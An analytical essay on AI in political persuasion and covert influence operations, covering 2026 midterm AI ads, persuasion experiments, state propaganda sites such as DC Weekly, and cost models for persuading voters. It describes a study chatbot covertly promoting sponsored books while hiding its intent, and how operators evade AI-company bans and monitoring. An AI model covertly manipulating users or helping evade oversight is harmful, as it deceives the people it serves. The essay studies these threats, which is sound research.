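Campaigns spent heavily on ads made with AI in the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 of these ads by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026), and by mid-October the count had risen to 220 (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that AI had helped make them (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that spending was more than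 3,000 times the 2024 level and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

Republicans then lost badly. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, a Democrat among the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio), won his Senate race in Texas. Tadepalli, citing the journalism organisation Poynter, adds that the campaigns themselves acknowledged the ads were not very effective.

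The advertisements were a poor test of AI's persuasive power, though. Wesleyan's count includes any ad that AI generated or enhanced, even if people wrote the argument. The ads were also static messages rather than conversations, and we can't tell from the election result whether they did better than ads the campaigns would have filmed without AI.

### What the polling errors show

Tadepalli looks for further evidence by comparing the election results with the polls. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, since they bought most of the AI ads. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

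But polls already include people whom the ads have persuaded. Campaigns had spent at least $80 million on AI ads by early September, and any lasting gain from those ads would have shown up in October's polls without causing an error. Ads could cause a polling error only by changing votes after the last interviews, and that error would be mixed with errors from other sources, such as who agrees to answer polls and who turns out to vote. Suppose that AI ads won the Republicans an extra half a point in the final days. Without the ads, the polls would have underestimated Democrats by four and a half points instead of four, but nobody could detect that half-point effect from the four-point error alone.

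Tadepalli's argument counts against a very large swing in the last few days, because a late gain of ten points for Republicans would be hard to reconcile with those results. But hardly any of the evidence on advertising gives reason to expect such a swing. It would be more informative to check whether Republicans did better relative to the polls in races where they used more AI. Even that comparison could mislead, because parties tend to spend most where they are already in trouble.

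### Do people resist AI persuaders?

People dislike the idea of a campaign contacting them by chatbot, but this may not stop them from talking to it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them and imagine hearing from a campaign on the other side. Participants were randomly told that either a person or a chatbot would contact them, and that the aim was either to inform or to persuade. On seven-point scales, they rated contact by AI 0.58 points less acceptable than contact by a person in the United States and 0.55 points less acceptable in Britain, and they rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower. Yet AI made almost no difference to their willingness to take part, with estimates of 0.02 in the United States and −0.03 in Britain.

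These people only imagined being contacted, so their answers may not predict what they would do with a real text. If the pattern holds, though, the harm is mainly to the sponsor's reputation. That is a concern for a candidate, but less so for a covert operator, who can hide both the sponsor and the AI.

Telling people that a chatbot favours the other party makes it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, one group read that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Their views moved 28% less than those of people who saw no message, with an interval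 from 16% to 40%. In the group that saw the message, 22% gave up the belief entirely, compared with 34% of those who didn't see it. The people who saw the message stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more than the other group.

The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested cut persuasion by about half without significantly reducing people's trust in AI in general. The estimated fall in trust was less than 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. This is encouraging, because a warning that put people off AI would also keep them from using its accurate answers. But people read the warning immediately before the conversation, when it was easy to remember, and an operator running its own chatbot would have no reason to show one. Platforms, schools or news organisations would have to warn people in advance, and the experiments don't show how long such a warning would work.

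In these experiments, suspicion reduced the effect of a conversation by a quarter to a half. A 1.7% reply rate is a bigger obstacle, because it cuts the number of conversations by a factor of almost 60.

### Covert selling

Covert persuasion by an assistant worked much better in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

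| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide the fact | 40.7% | 9.5% |

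The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero. Even people who had seen the labels scored poorly. The warning and labels together didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, unlike the warning about political persuasion. Perhaps shoppers are used to sponsored products and don't mind choosing one that sounds good.

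People were also fairly content with the books the chatbot had sold them. When the researchers offered a dollar for each book, people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as people who had used the search engine. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by only about 5 percentage points.

This shows that an assistant can persuade people covertly, but this one had advantages that the one arguing about UBI lacked. Everyone had come to choose a book, so it could promote sponsored titles in every conversation without changing the subject. It also controlled which books people saw, and it only needed to influence a choice between titles that most people had no strong feelings about. Even so, telling it to hide its intentions cut its advantage over the search engine from 39 percentage points to 18.

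A political equivalent might be a voter asking an assistant about local candidates they have never heard of. The assistant could describe one candidate more warmly than the others, much as it did with the books. People rarely ask assistants for voting recommendations at present, so the opportunity for this kind of influence is small, but it would grow if they came to rely on assistants for this.

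### Laboratory results against impressions of the world

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI can be very persuasive in experiments but calls this the "easy" part. Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention and to change an opinion they already hold. Tadepalli similarly points out that a canvasser has to start talking before the door closes, and adds that participants in experiments tend to trust the AI and may not hold their views very strongly.

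The text-message campaigns support this view. The stealth experiment does too, with the qualification that attention limits how much of an argument people will sit through, as well as how many people hear any of it. If everyone had heard the argument about UBI, the average effect would only have doubled. To get close to the effect of an overt conversation, the assistant would also have had to hold people's attention for much longer on a subject they hadn't asked about.

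Linch is more sceptical about the AI systems themselves and places their persuasive ability between a typical person's and a typical professional's. Experiments in which AI beat champion debaters would suggest a much higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Linch counts winning attention, building relationships and shaping what people think others believe as parts of persuasion. An AI could beat any debater in a ten-minute exchange and still be worse than a good salesperson at all three.

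However, people's impressions are unreliable evidence about covert persuasion. Tadepalli asks whether anyone has seen a bot account change someone's mind, but the bots that people recognise are likely to be the clumsy ones. An operation that persuaded people without their noticing would look the same to them as one that failed. AI canvassing was also still new in 2026, so it is hard to tell whether it doesn't work or whether few people have tried it seriously.

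A campaign could measure how much of the effect survives by randomly leaving some voters off its chatbot's contact list and surveying both groups afterwards. Acronym did much the same with its online advertising in 2020. The comparison would have to include the voters who never replied and would need to be large, because an effect on 2% of the people contacted is hard to detect in an average over all of them.

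## What has AI changed in the covert operations found so far?

A legal campaign could run that comparison and publish the result, but covert operators have no reason to. Researchers therefore depend on what investigators happen to find, such as fake news sites, banned accounts and, since 2024, the operators' requests to chatbots. Researchers learn most about the early steps of an operation from these traces. Investigators can count the articles and accounts and identify the languages used. They can sometimes estimate how many people saw the material, but almost never learn whether it changed anyone's mind.

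### A propaganda site before and after AI

The most informative case is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian operation. Its journalists were fictional, and most of its articles came from other outlets. These articles were probably there to make the site look genuine, so that it could also publish invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated its false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

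In September 2023 the operators changed how they produced the filler. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, every article was copied nearly word for word from one of a few outlets, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day the wording was new, and web searches for snippets of it found no matches. But the facts, quotations and pictures still often matched a story that another outlet, such as Fox News, had published the same day. One article from the first day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Stray notes in other articles revealed some of the operators' instructions to the AI, such as to take a cynical tone about NATO or to favour Trump over Biden. The operators also had the AI score possible source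 articles for importance.

This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of how much AI added to a real operation. The site pursued the same aims before and after it adopted AI, so its earlier output shows roughly what the operators would have done without AI. For most operations, investigators see only the period with AI.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before it, because output had dropped in the two months just before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the gain. Their totals imply very roughly 65 to 80 articles a day before AI and 160 to 195 afterwards, so the operators already had plenty of content before the switch. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Internet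 Research Agency (IRA), with 400 staff, published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016. Before AI, DC Weekly published about half that number by copying and pasting, although the IRA's staff had to write their posts and play the characters who posted them.

The articles also covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues modeled each article as a mixture of 28 topics and calculated the mixture's entropy, which is zero for a single topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose by about half, from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures the mix of topics within a typical article, so a site that published one article on each of a thousand subjects could still score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth, because the operators could now rewrite mainstream news with the slant they wanted and translate Russian state media into English.

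A separate classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 on particular subjects. Between June and October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could have led to more articles about weapons, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The researchers could not tell whether the operators wanted this mix or it was a side effect of using different sources.

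To test whether the additional articles were worse, the researchers randomly chose ten articles from each period, all about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and ran a survey experiment with 880 Americans. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles raised it slightly more than the AI-assisted ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the website's credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

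On this subject, the AI versions were about as persuasive as the copied articles, not more. That was a demanding comparison, because the copied articles came from professional partisan news outlets. AI also gave the operators text that a web search would not trace to its source, which probably made the site harder to expose.

Wack and colleagues had the articles but no record of visits, so their study can't show whether any of this brought the site more readers. Publishing 2.4 times as much filler helps only if it attracts visitors or makes the invented stories look more trustworthy to them. The yacht story spread because people on social media repeated it, and nobody knows whether it would have spread less without copied articles around it. The operators may also have changed other things in September, such as their budget or staff, and the slowdown beforehand suggests that they may have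 been reorganising. Wack told PsyPost that the results probably understate AI's impact because of this campaign's focus (Dolan, 2025, *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*). That may be true of production, but we can't check whether it is true of influence without readership data.

### Faster production and uneven quality

Other operations have also used AI to produce more. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, reviewed nine of them for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. CopyCop, a Russian-linked network of fake news sites, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels praising China, had produced over 4,500 videos with AI voiceovers by 2023. Operators also used AI for routine work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators from China who asked ChatGPT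 for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically and had it extract usernames and format spreadsheets.

Most of the content in Graphika's nine cases was poor. The Chinese operation Spamouflage used AI news presenters whose lips did not match their words. Another Chinese network disguised articles from the state broadcaster CGTN but left the CGTN logo on some pictures. CopyCop published nearly identical headlines on several of its sites and sometimes left its instructions to the AI in the text. Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that language models would make operations more credible and harder to discover. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that such expectations were largely overstated, and that AI has instead made it easy to run a careless operation.

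This seems to conflict with the DC Weekly survey, in which readers found the AI articles credible. But the survey tested ordinary written articles, which even GPT-3 could produce well, while Graphika's worst examples are mostly video, audio and pictures from 2023 to 2025. Tools for making these have since improved. Many of the other mistakes came from operators not checking their work, which a better model would not necessarily fix. Mistakes also help investigators find an operation, so careless operators are probably overrepresented among known cases.

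The improvement in **languages** is easier to see. The network that disguised CGTN articles worked in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese, and CopyCop ran fake fact-checking sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 made a revealing error in text that ChatGPT did not write. Its operators ran a fake research group, the International Burke Institute, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that the group's posts came from Russians. But an article on the group's website called Germany's former governing parties "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the German nickname for that alliance. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) cites this as a clue that someone had machine-translated the article from a Slavic language.

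Before AI, an operator in Moscow who wanted to reach Swahili speakers had to find someone who wrote good Swahili. AI removes that requirement, which probably makes a real difference, and a larger one for a small group than for a state with a foreign-language service. But Graphika gives no evidence that the Swahili sites found many readers.

### Few signs of an audience

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that these operations still reached few real people, judging by likes, comments and shares. Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitated the websites of the *Washington Post* and Fox News, attracted little attention outside existing pro-Kremlin communities. Before Moldova's 2025 parliamentary election, AI-made posts attacking the president circulated mainly among the operation's own accounts and those that regularly amplified it.

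Operations without generative AI had the same problem. Before the 2022 American midterms, Twitter found six networks linked to China and Iran. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) reports that 592,333 of their 705,864 tweets, or 84%, received no likes. DiResta worked on the analysis at the Stanford Internet Observatory.

An operation can also reach people who don't like or comment on its posts. Shadow Play's channels had 120 million views, or nearly 27,000 per video, but some videos had no comments, and fake accounts probably wrote many of the comments on others. Graphika treats this as a lack of real engagement. Some of the views may be fake too, but people do watch videos without commenting, and Russian television changed votes in Ukraine even though broadcasts have no likes or comments to count. CopyCop's posts also received little engagement, yet VIGINUM,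 the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both could be true, because a story can spread through other people's accounts while the original post gets few likes.

The size of a network is an even poorer guide to its audience. On 27 August 2026, X said it had identified about 200,000 fake accounts run from China. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and data centres. X did not explain what the rest were doing, according to *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026). The number is also not a sign of what AI makes possible, because Twitter suspended a network of about the same size in 2019, during the Hong Kong protests, and in 2020 found 150,000 accounts amplifying another 23,750.

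In October 2026, before the midterms, X suspended a further 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). OpenAI had already found related activity in June, when it banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that were probably Chinese. One group produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI reports no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own accounts. This finding is more believable because OpenAI depends on new data centres and has an interest in linking opposition to them with a foreign government.

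### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates many of the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far an operation's content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the content spreads | AI-assisted operation that OpenAI put there |
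|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread to real communities | |
| 2 | Several platforms without such spread, or one platform with it | A fake outlet called Focus Lens News (low end) |
| 3 | Several platforms, with spread to real users | International Burke Institute (low end) |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream news coverage | Iranian fake journalists |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Russian front organisation in Latin America |
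| 6 | It prompts a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence | |

Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of the first five cases OpenAI published, in May 2024, scored above 2. Few of OpenAI's later cases scored above 2 until October 2026.

The scale is useful because investigators can apply it using public evidence, but it does not measure persuasion. A false story can reach Category 5 because a famous person mocks it. The steps between categories aren't equal, so an operation rated 4 did not necessarily reach twice as many people as one rated 2. The rating also covers the whole operation, including what people did without AI. For example, the International Burke Institute's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but its social media posts, ChatGPT's main contribution, typically got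 few views.

### Old methods with some help from AI

The two highest ratings come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, was the first it had rated 5. The operators appear to have controlled a research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The centre's local employees produced most of its published research themselves and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

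The operation also spread forgeries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, appeared to show a water company employee revealing that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim, which suggests that officials thought it was spreading, but doesn't show how many people believed it before or after the denial.

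AI seems to have contributed little to what made Dark Clark unusual. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with it (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). They also used it for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts. These may have included the forgeries that drew official denials, but a person could have written a short script about water supplies, and the KGB spread a false story in 1983 with an anonymous letter. OpenAI itself said the two operations it disrupted "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

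The Iranian operation relied on AI more. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

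Those articles appeared over about 15 months, or fewer than seven a month. One fluent writer could have produced that many without AI. ChatGPT probably helped most by letting people who worked in Persian write well enough for foreign editors. The outlets then supplied the readers, which the comments had failed to attract. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that Chinese operators had already placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets. For an operator without followers, one accepted article may be worth more than thousands of automatic comments. Still, many of the Iranian stories drew little reaction from readers.

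### Do weak operations mean that AI adds little?

The known cases are reasonable evidence that AI-generated text and video do not usually bring an operator an audience, since many groups have tried using them and mostly failed. They are weaker evidence that AI has added little to the best operations, because investigators see only the ones they catch.

If skilled operations are harder to find, the known operations will seem less effective than AI operations are overall. Suppose 100 operations use AI, of which 90 are clumsy and 10 are skilled and effective. If investigators find half of the clumsy ones and a tenth of the skilled ones, they will know of 45 clumsy operations and one skilled one. About 2% of the known operations would be effective, compared with 10% of all of them. But successful operations may instead be easier to find, because stories that spread widely attract journalists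 and fact-checkers. This applies less to operations that work in private messages or leave no public claim to check. OpenAI gave the Focus Lens News operation a low rating for its public activity but had too little evidence to assess its covert activity, which included deceiving people directly.

AI companies are also more likely to find operations that use their own models. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute began with posts that its own model had generated, and the company would have been less likely to notice an operator who used an open model on a private computer. Even when OpenAI catches an operator, it may see only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese operator who used more than one company's models. If an operator wrote articles with Claude, translated them with Gemini and used ChatGPT only for reports to the boss, OpenAI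 would conclude that AI mostly did office work, and something similar could have happened with Dark Clark.

Overall usage figures don't fill this gap. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy cite Anthropic's finding that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of the use of its models in 2024, rising to just over 1% shortly before the American election. But that includes ordinary people asking about elections, and a covert operation needs very little of a chatbot's capacity. They also cite Meta's conclusion that AI's effect on that year's elections was "modest and limited in scope" on its platforms. That conclusion is more relevant because Meta can see how far posts spread, but it depends on Meta recognising which posts belonged to an operation.

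Independent researchers are now less able to check what the companies report. Platforms used to give researchers data on the networks they removed, and the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. American agencies have also cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign operations, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). A fall in the number of known operations could therefore mean that fewer people are looking for them.

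Operators' own claims of success are no better evidence. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses. The Iranian group also used it to draft internal reports. People whose pay or budget depends on results have good reason to count every view as a success and to take credit for stories that would have spread anyway. The KGB's optimistic reports on its AIDS campaign had the same weakness. Such documents are more reliable on what operators had less reason to exaggerate, such as the wages and hiring that Dark Clark's operators discussed with ChatGPT.

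Engagement is also the wrong measure for some aims. In January 2026, X's head of product accused the Chinese government of flooding search results with pornography during political unrest to hide news of it. Those posts can work even if nobody likes them. Some planted stories may also matter because chatbots later repeat them, even if few people read the originals.

### What would show uplift

Visitor records would have made the DC Weekly study far more informative. If real visits had risen after September 2023 while visits to similar sites that still copied their articles stayed flat, AI would be a likely cause of the increase. The operators probably had these records for their own site, and investigators sometimes obtain an operation's records through leaks or court cases.

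AI could also reduce the number of people an operation needs, which staffing records could show. An agency that reached the same audience with 40 people instead of 400 would gain a great deal even if its posts were no more persuasive. A small firm would also gain if AI let it offer influence services it previously could not. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that generative AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services. A count of new firms would support his claim only if investigators had searched equally hard for such firms before.

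Researchers could measure the effect on opinion by repeating what Eady and colleagues did for the Russian tweets of 2016. Platforms have the exposure data. X could match posts from the network's 200,000 accounts to the feeds of users who agreed to take surveys, then find out how many people the network reached and look for changes in their views. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would also have to compare AI-written posts with human-written ones from the same operation, shown to similar people.

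## How much cheaper does AI make it to change a vote?

Outsiders have to estimate how much AI saved DC Weekly's operators. The most useful measure is the cost per persuaded voter, which is total spending, including the cost of reaching people, divided by the number of people whose position changed. Chen and colleagues estimated this for chatbots and for ordinary campaign advertisements, and they included the cost of getting someone to talk to a chatbot.

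### From two experiments to a price

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 people online. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, some discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest watched something unrelated. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people 0.36 points and the video 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The chatbot claimed to be human to some participants, which made no detectable difference. Another experiment, with 5,267 people, used a newer model, covered three policies, and replaced the video with campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The ads and the chatbot won over almost the same share of people.

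The cost model uses one result from the 2024 experiment. Support for the lower fees rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after either treatment and was still up about 5 points a month later. So for every 100 people who pay attention, about five are persuaded. In this model, a "vote" is a position on a policy that changes and stays changed for a month, which is easier to achieve than changing someone's ballot in a presidential race.

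Real viewers pay less attention to an ad than survey participants do. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of its effect an unskippable YouTube ad would keep in real life. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The model uses the lowest answer, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one person in 2,000 viewers. Campaign professionals said ads in the 2024 election cost about $50 per 1,000 views, so persuading one person costs about $100.

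To estimate the chatbot's cost, the researchers considered three ways of recruiting people to talk to it. They ran ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, ran similar ads that offered $1 for a conversation, and priced recruitment through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

| Method | Cost of one view or conversation | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
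|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The Meta figures count anyone who wrote at least one message. Counting only people who wrote two or more would raise the paid figure from $53 to about $73.

At these prices, a chatbot persuades about 1.4 to 2.1 times as many people per dollar as advertising. The final version, in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, gives almost the same range, $48 to $75 against $100, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

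Newer models are probably more persuasive. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues found them about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on the same immigration policy. If that advantage lasts as well as the earlier effects did, the cost of persuading one person with a chatbot falls to between $32 and $49, and a campaign would persuade two to three times as many people per dollar as it would through advertising.

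### A ranking that depends on the discount

The model cuts the ad's effect to 1% of its size in the survey but leaves the chatbot's at 100%. There is some reason to treat them differently, since a person who types replies must be paying attention and a YouTube viewer may be looking away. But Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than Prolific participants, so 100% is probably too high. With the most expensive recruitment method, the chatbot costs more per persuaded voter than the ad if it keeps less than about three quarters of its survey effect. With the cheapest method, that threshold is about half.

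The ad's discount matters even more. Using the median expert's estimate of 14%, the ad persuades seven people per 1,000 views instead of half a person, and the cost per person persuaded falls from $100 to about $7. Advertising is then seven to ten times cheaper than the chatbot.

Field evidence favours the pessimistic figure. When Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's feeds in 2020, their best estimate was 0.35 votes per 1,000 impressions, close to the cost model's 0.5 and far below 7. But that estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero, and the experiment measured votes for candidates, which should be harder to change than policy opinions.

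The price of ads is also uncertain. Google's own figures for unskippable ads were $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At those prices, advertising would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, even with the 1% discount. Campaigns paid much more in 2024, partly because they were bidding against each other. A foreign operation advertising in a quiet year might therefore find ordinary ads far cheaper than a chatbot, if the platform didn't discover who was paying.

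### Why advertising is still easier to scale

Although the chatbot's estimated price was lower, Chen and colleagues judged ordinary methods easier to scale. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so an operation that got every one of them to talk to the chatbot would persuade about 5,500 people before running out of recruits. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million viewers, which would persuade about 21,000 voters at the model's pessimistic rate.

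Meta has many users, but few of them want to talk politics with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid ad, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. One campaign's text messages in 2026 had a similar reply rate, 1.7%. If an operation showed the ad to 130 million American adults, the same 0.9% rate would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. That total is larger than YouTube's only because the calculation assumes an audience three times the size. The estimate may also be too high, because a university placed the ads and people tend to respond better to universities than to other sponsors.

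### What AI saves on writing

An operation that doesn't use chatbots can still save money by having AI write its posts. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimated the savings from journalists' reports on Russian troll farms, which suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post cost about $0.44 when averaged over these ranges.

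Musser assumed that a model would draft the posts and a person would approve or reject each one. The cost of a usable post is then

*(cost of writing one by hand ÷ how much faster reviewing is + cost of running the model) ÷ share of drafts that are usable*

Suppose reviewing a draft is six times as fast as writing a post, running the model costs one cent per draft, and three quarters of the drafts are usable. Each draft then costs about 8 cents and each usable post about 11 cents, which is 75% less than writing a post by hand. Musser didn't know how much faster reviewing would be and tried values from two to ten times. On average, AI started to save money once a quarter of its drafts were usable. With three quarters usable, it saved about two thirds of the writing cost, or $3 million over 10 million posts. The 95% interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million because so little is known about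 wages and working speed.

AI companies can ban propagandists, but bans add little to the cost of a campaign. Musser assumed that each ban would take up between half an hour and two hours of one worker's time. An operator can also switch to an open model, if one is available. If that model produces usable posts 70% of the time, compared with 75% for the company's model, monitoring can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts.

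Models of a given quality have become much cheaper since 2023, but this hardly changes the result, because most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wages. In the example above, a free model would lower the cost of a post from 11 cents to 10. A better model would save more. If every draft were usable, a post would cost 8 cents, and if nobody had to check the drafts, it would cost one cent, a saving of 98%. Some operators, including CopyCop's, already seem to skip careful checking.

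### The ceiling on savings from cheaper content

Musser's figures cover only the cost of producing content, which he notes is often less than the cost of maintaining a large network of fake accounts. This limits how much more an operation can do on the same budget when content gets cheaper. Let *s* be content's share of an operation's total cost and *c* the fraction by which AI cuts the cost of content. Total cost then falls by *s × c*, and the same budget pays for *1 ÷ (1 − s × c)* times as much activity. If content is 20% of the cost and AI makes it 90% cheaper, total cost falls by 18% and the operation can reach about 22% more people.

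| Content's share of total cost | Extra reach if AI cuts content cost by 90% | Extra reach if content becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 22% | 25% |
| 50% | 82% | 100% |
| 80% | 257% | 400% |

Outsiders seldom know what share of a campaign's budget goes to writing content. Musser cites an estimate that the Internet Research Agency had a budget of $10 million in 2014, about half of it apparently for wages. If every employee had written posts, writing would have been half the cost. Cutting the cost of writing by two thirds would then have let the agency reach about 50% more people on the same budget, and free writing would at most have doubled its reach. Some employees did other jobs, so the real gain would have been smaller.

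The formula also generously assumes that each extra dollar buys as much reach as the last, even though few users saw most of the agency's tweets. And if every campaign spends its savings on ads, the price of ads will rise. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026) describes synthetic content as already prevalent across most social media sites. Any new post therefore has more to compete with.

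### When the ceiling fails

The ceiling holds only if AI doesn't reduce the cost of reaching people. If AI also cuts that cost by a fraction *d*, total cost falls by a further *(1 − s) × d*. For the operation that spends 20% of its budget on content, if AI halves the cost of everything else, total cost falls by 58%, and the same budget reaches 2.4 times as many people instead of 1.2 times.

**Running accounts** is the most direct way this could happen. The Chinese operators who asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms were trying to automate this work. But even if AI writes believable posts for a thousand accounts, a platform can still notice that the same people control them. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten their identity checks as AI improves.

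**Translation** can let an operation reach an audience it couldn't address before. A group with no Swahili speakers spent nothing on Swahili content, so the formula, which counts only savings, doesn't include this gain.

**Conversation** is the task where AI most clearly removes a staffing limit. Holding the 1.1 million conversations in the Meta projection, at 14 minutes each, would take about 260,000 hours of work. Finishing in a month would take about 1,600 people typing full time, well over twice the 600 employees the Internet Research Agency had in 2014. At 5 cents per conversation, AI could hold them all for about $55,000.

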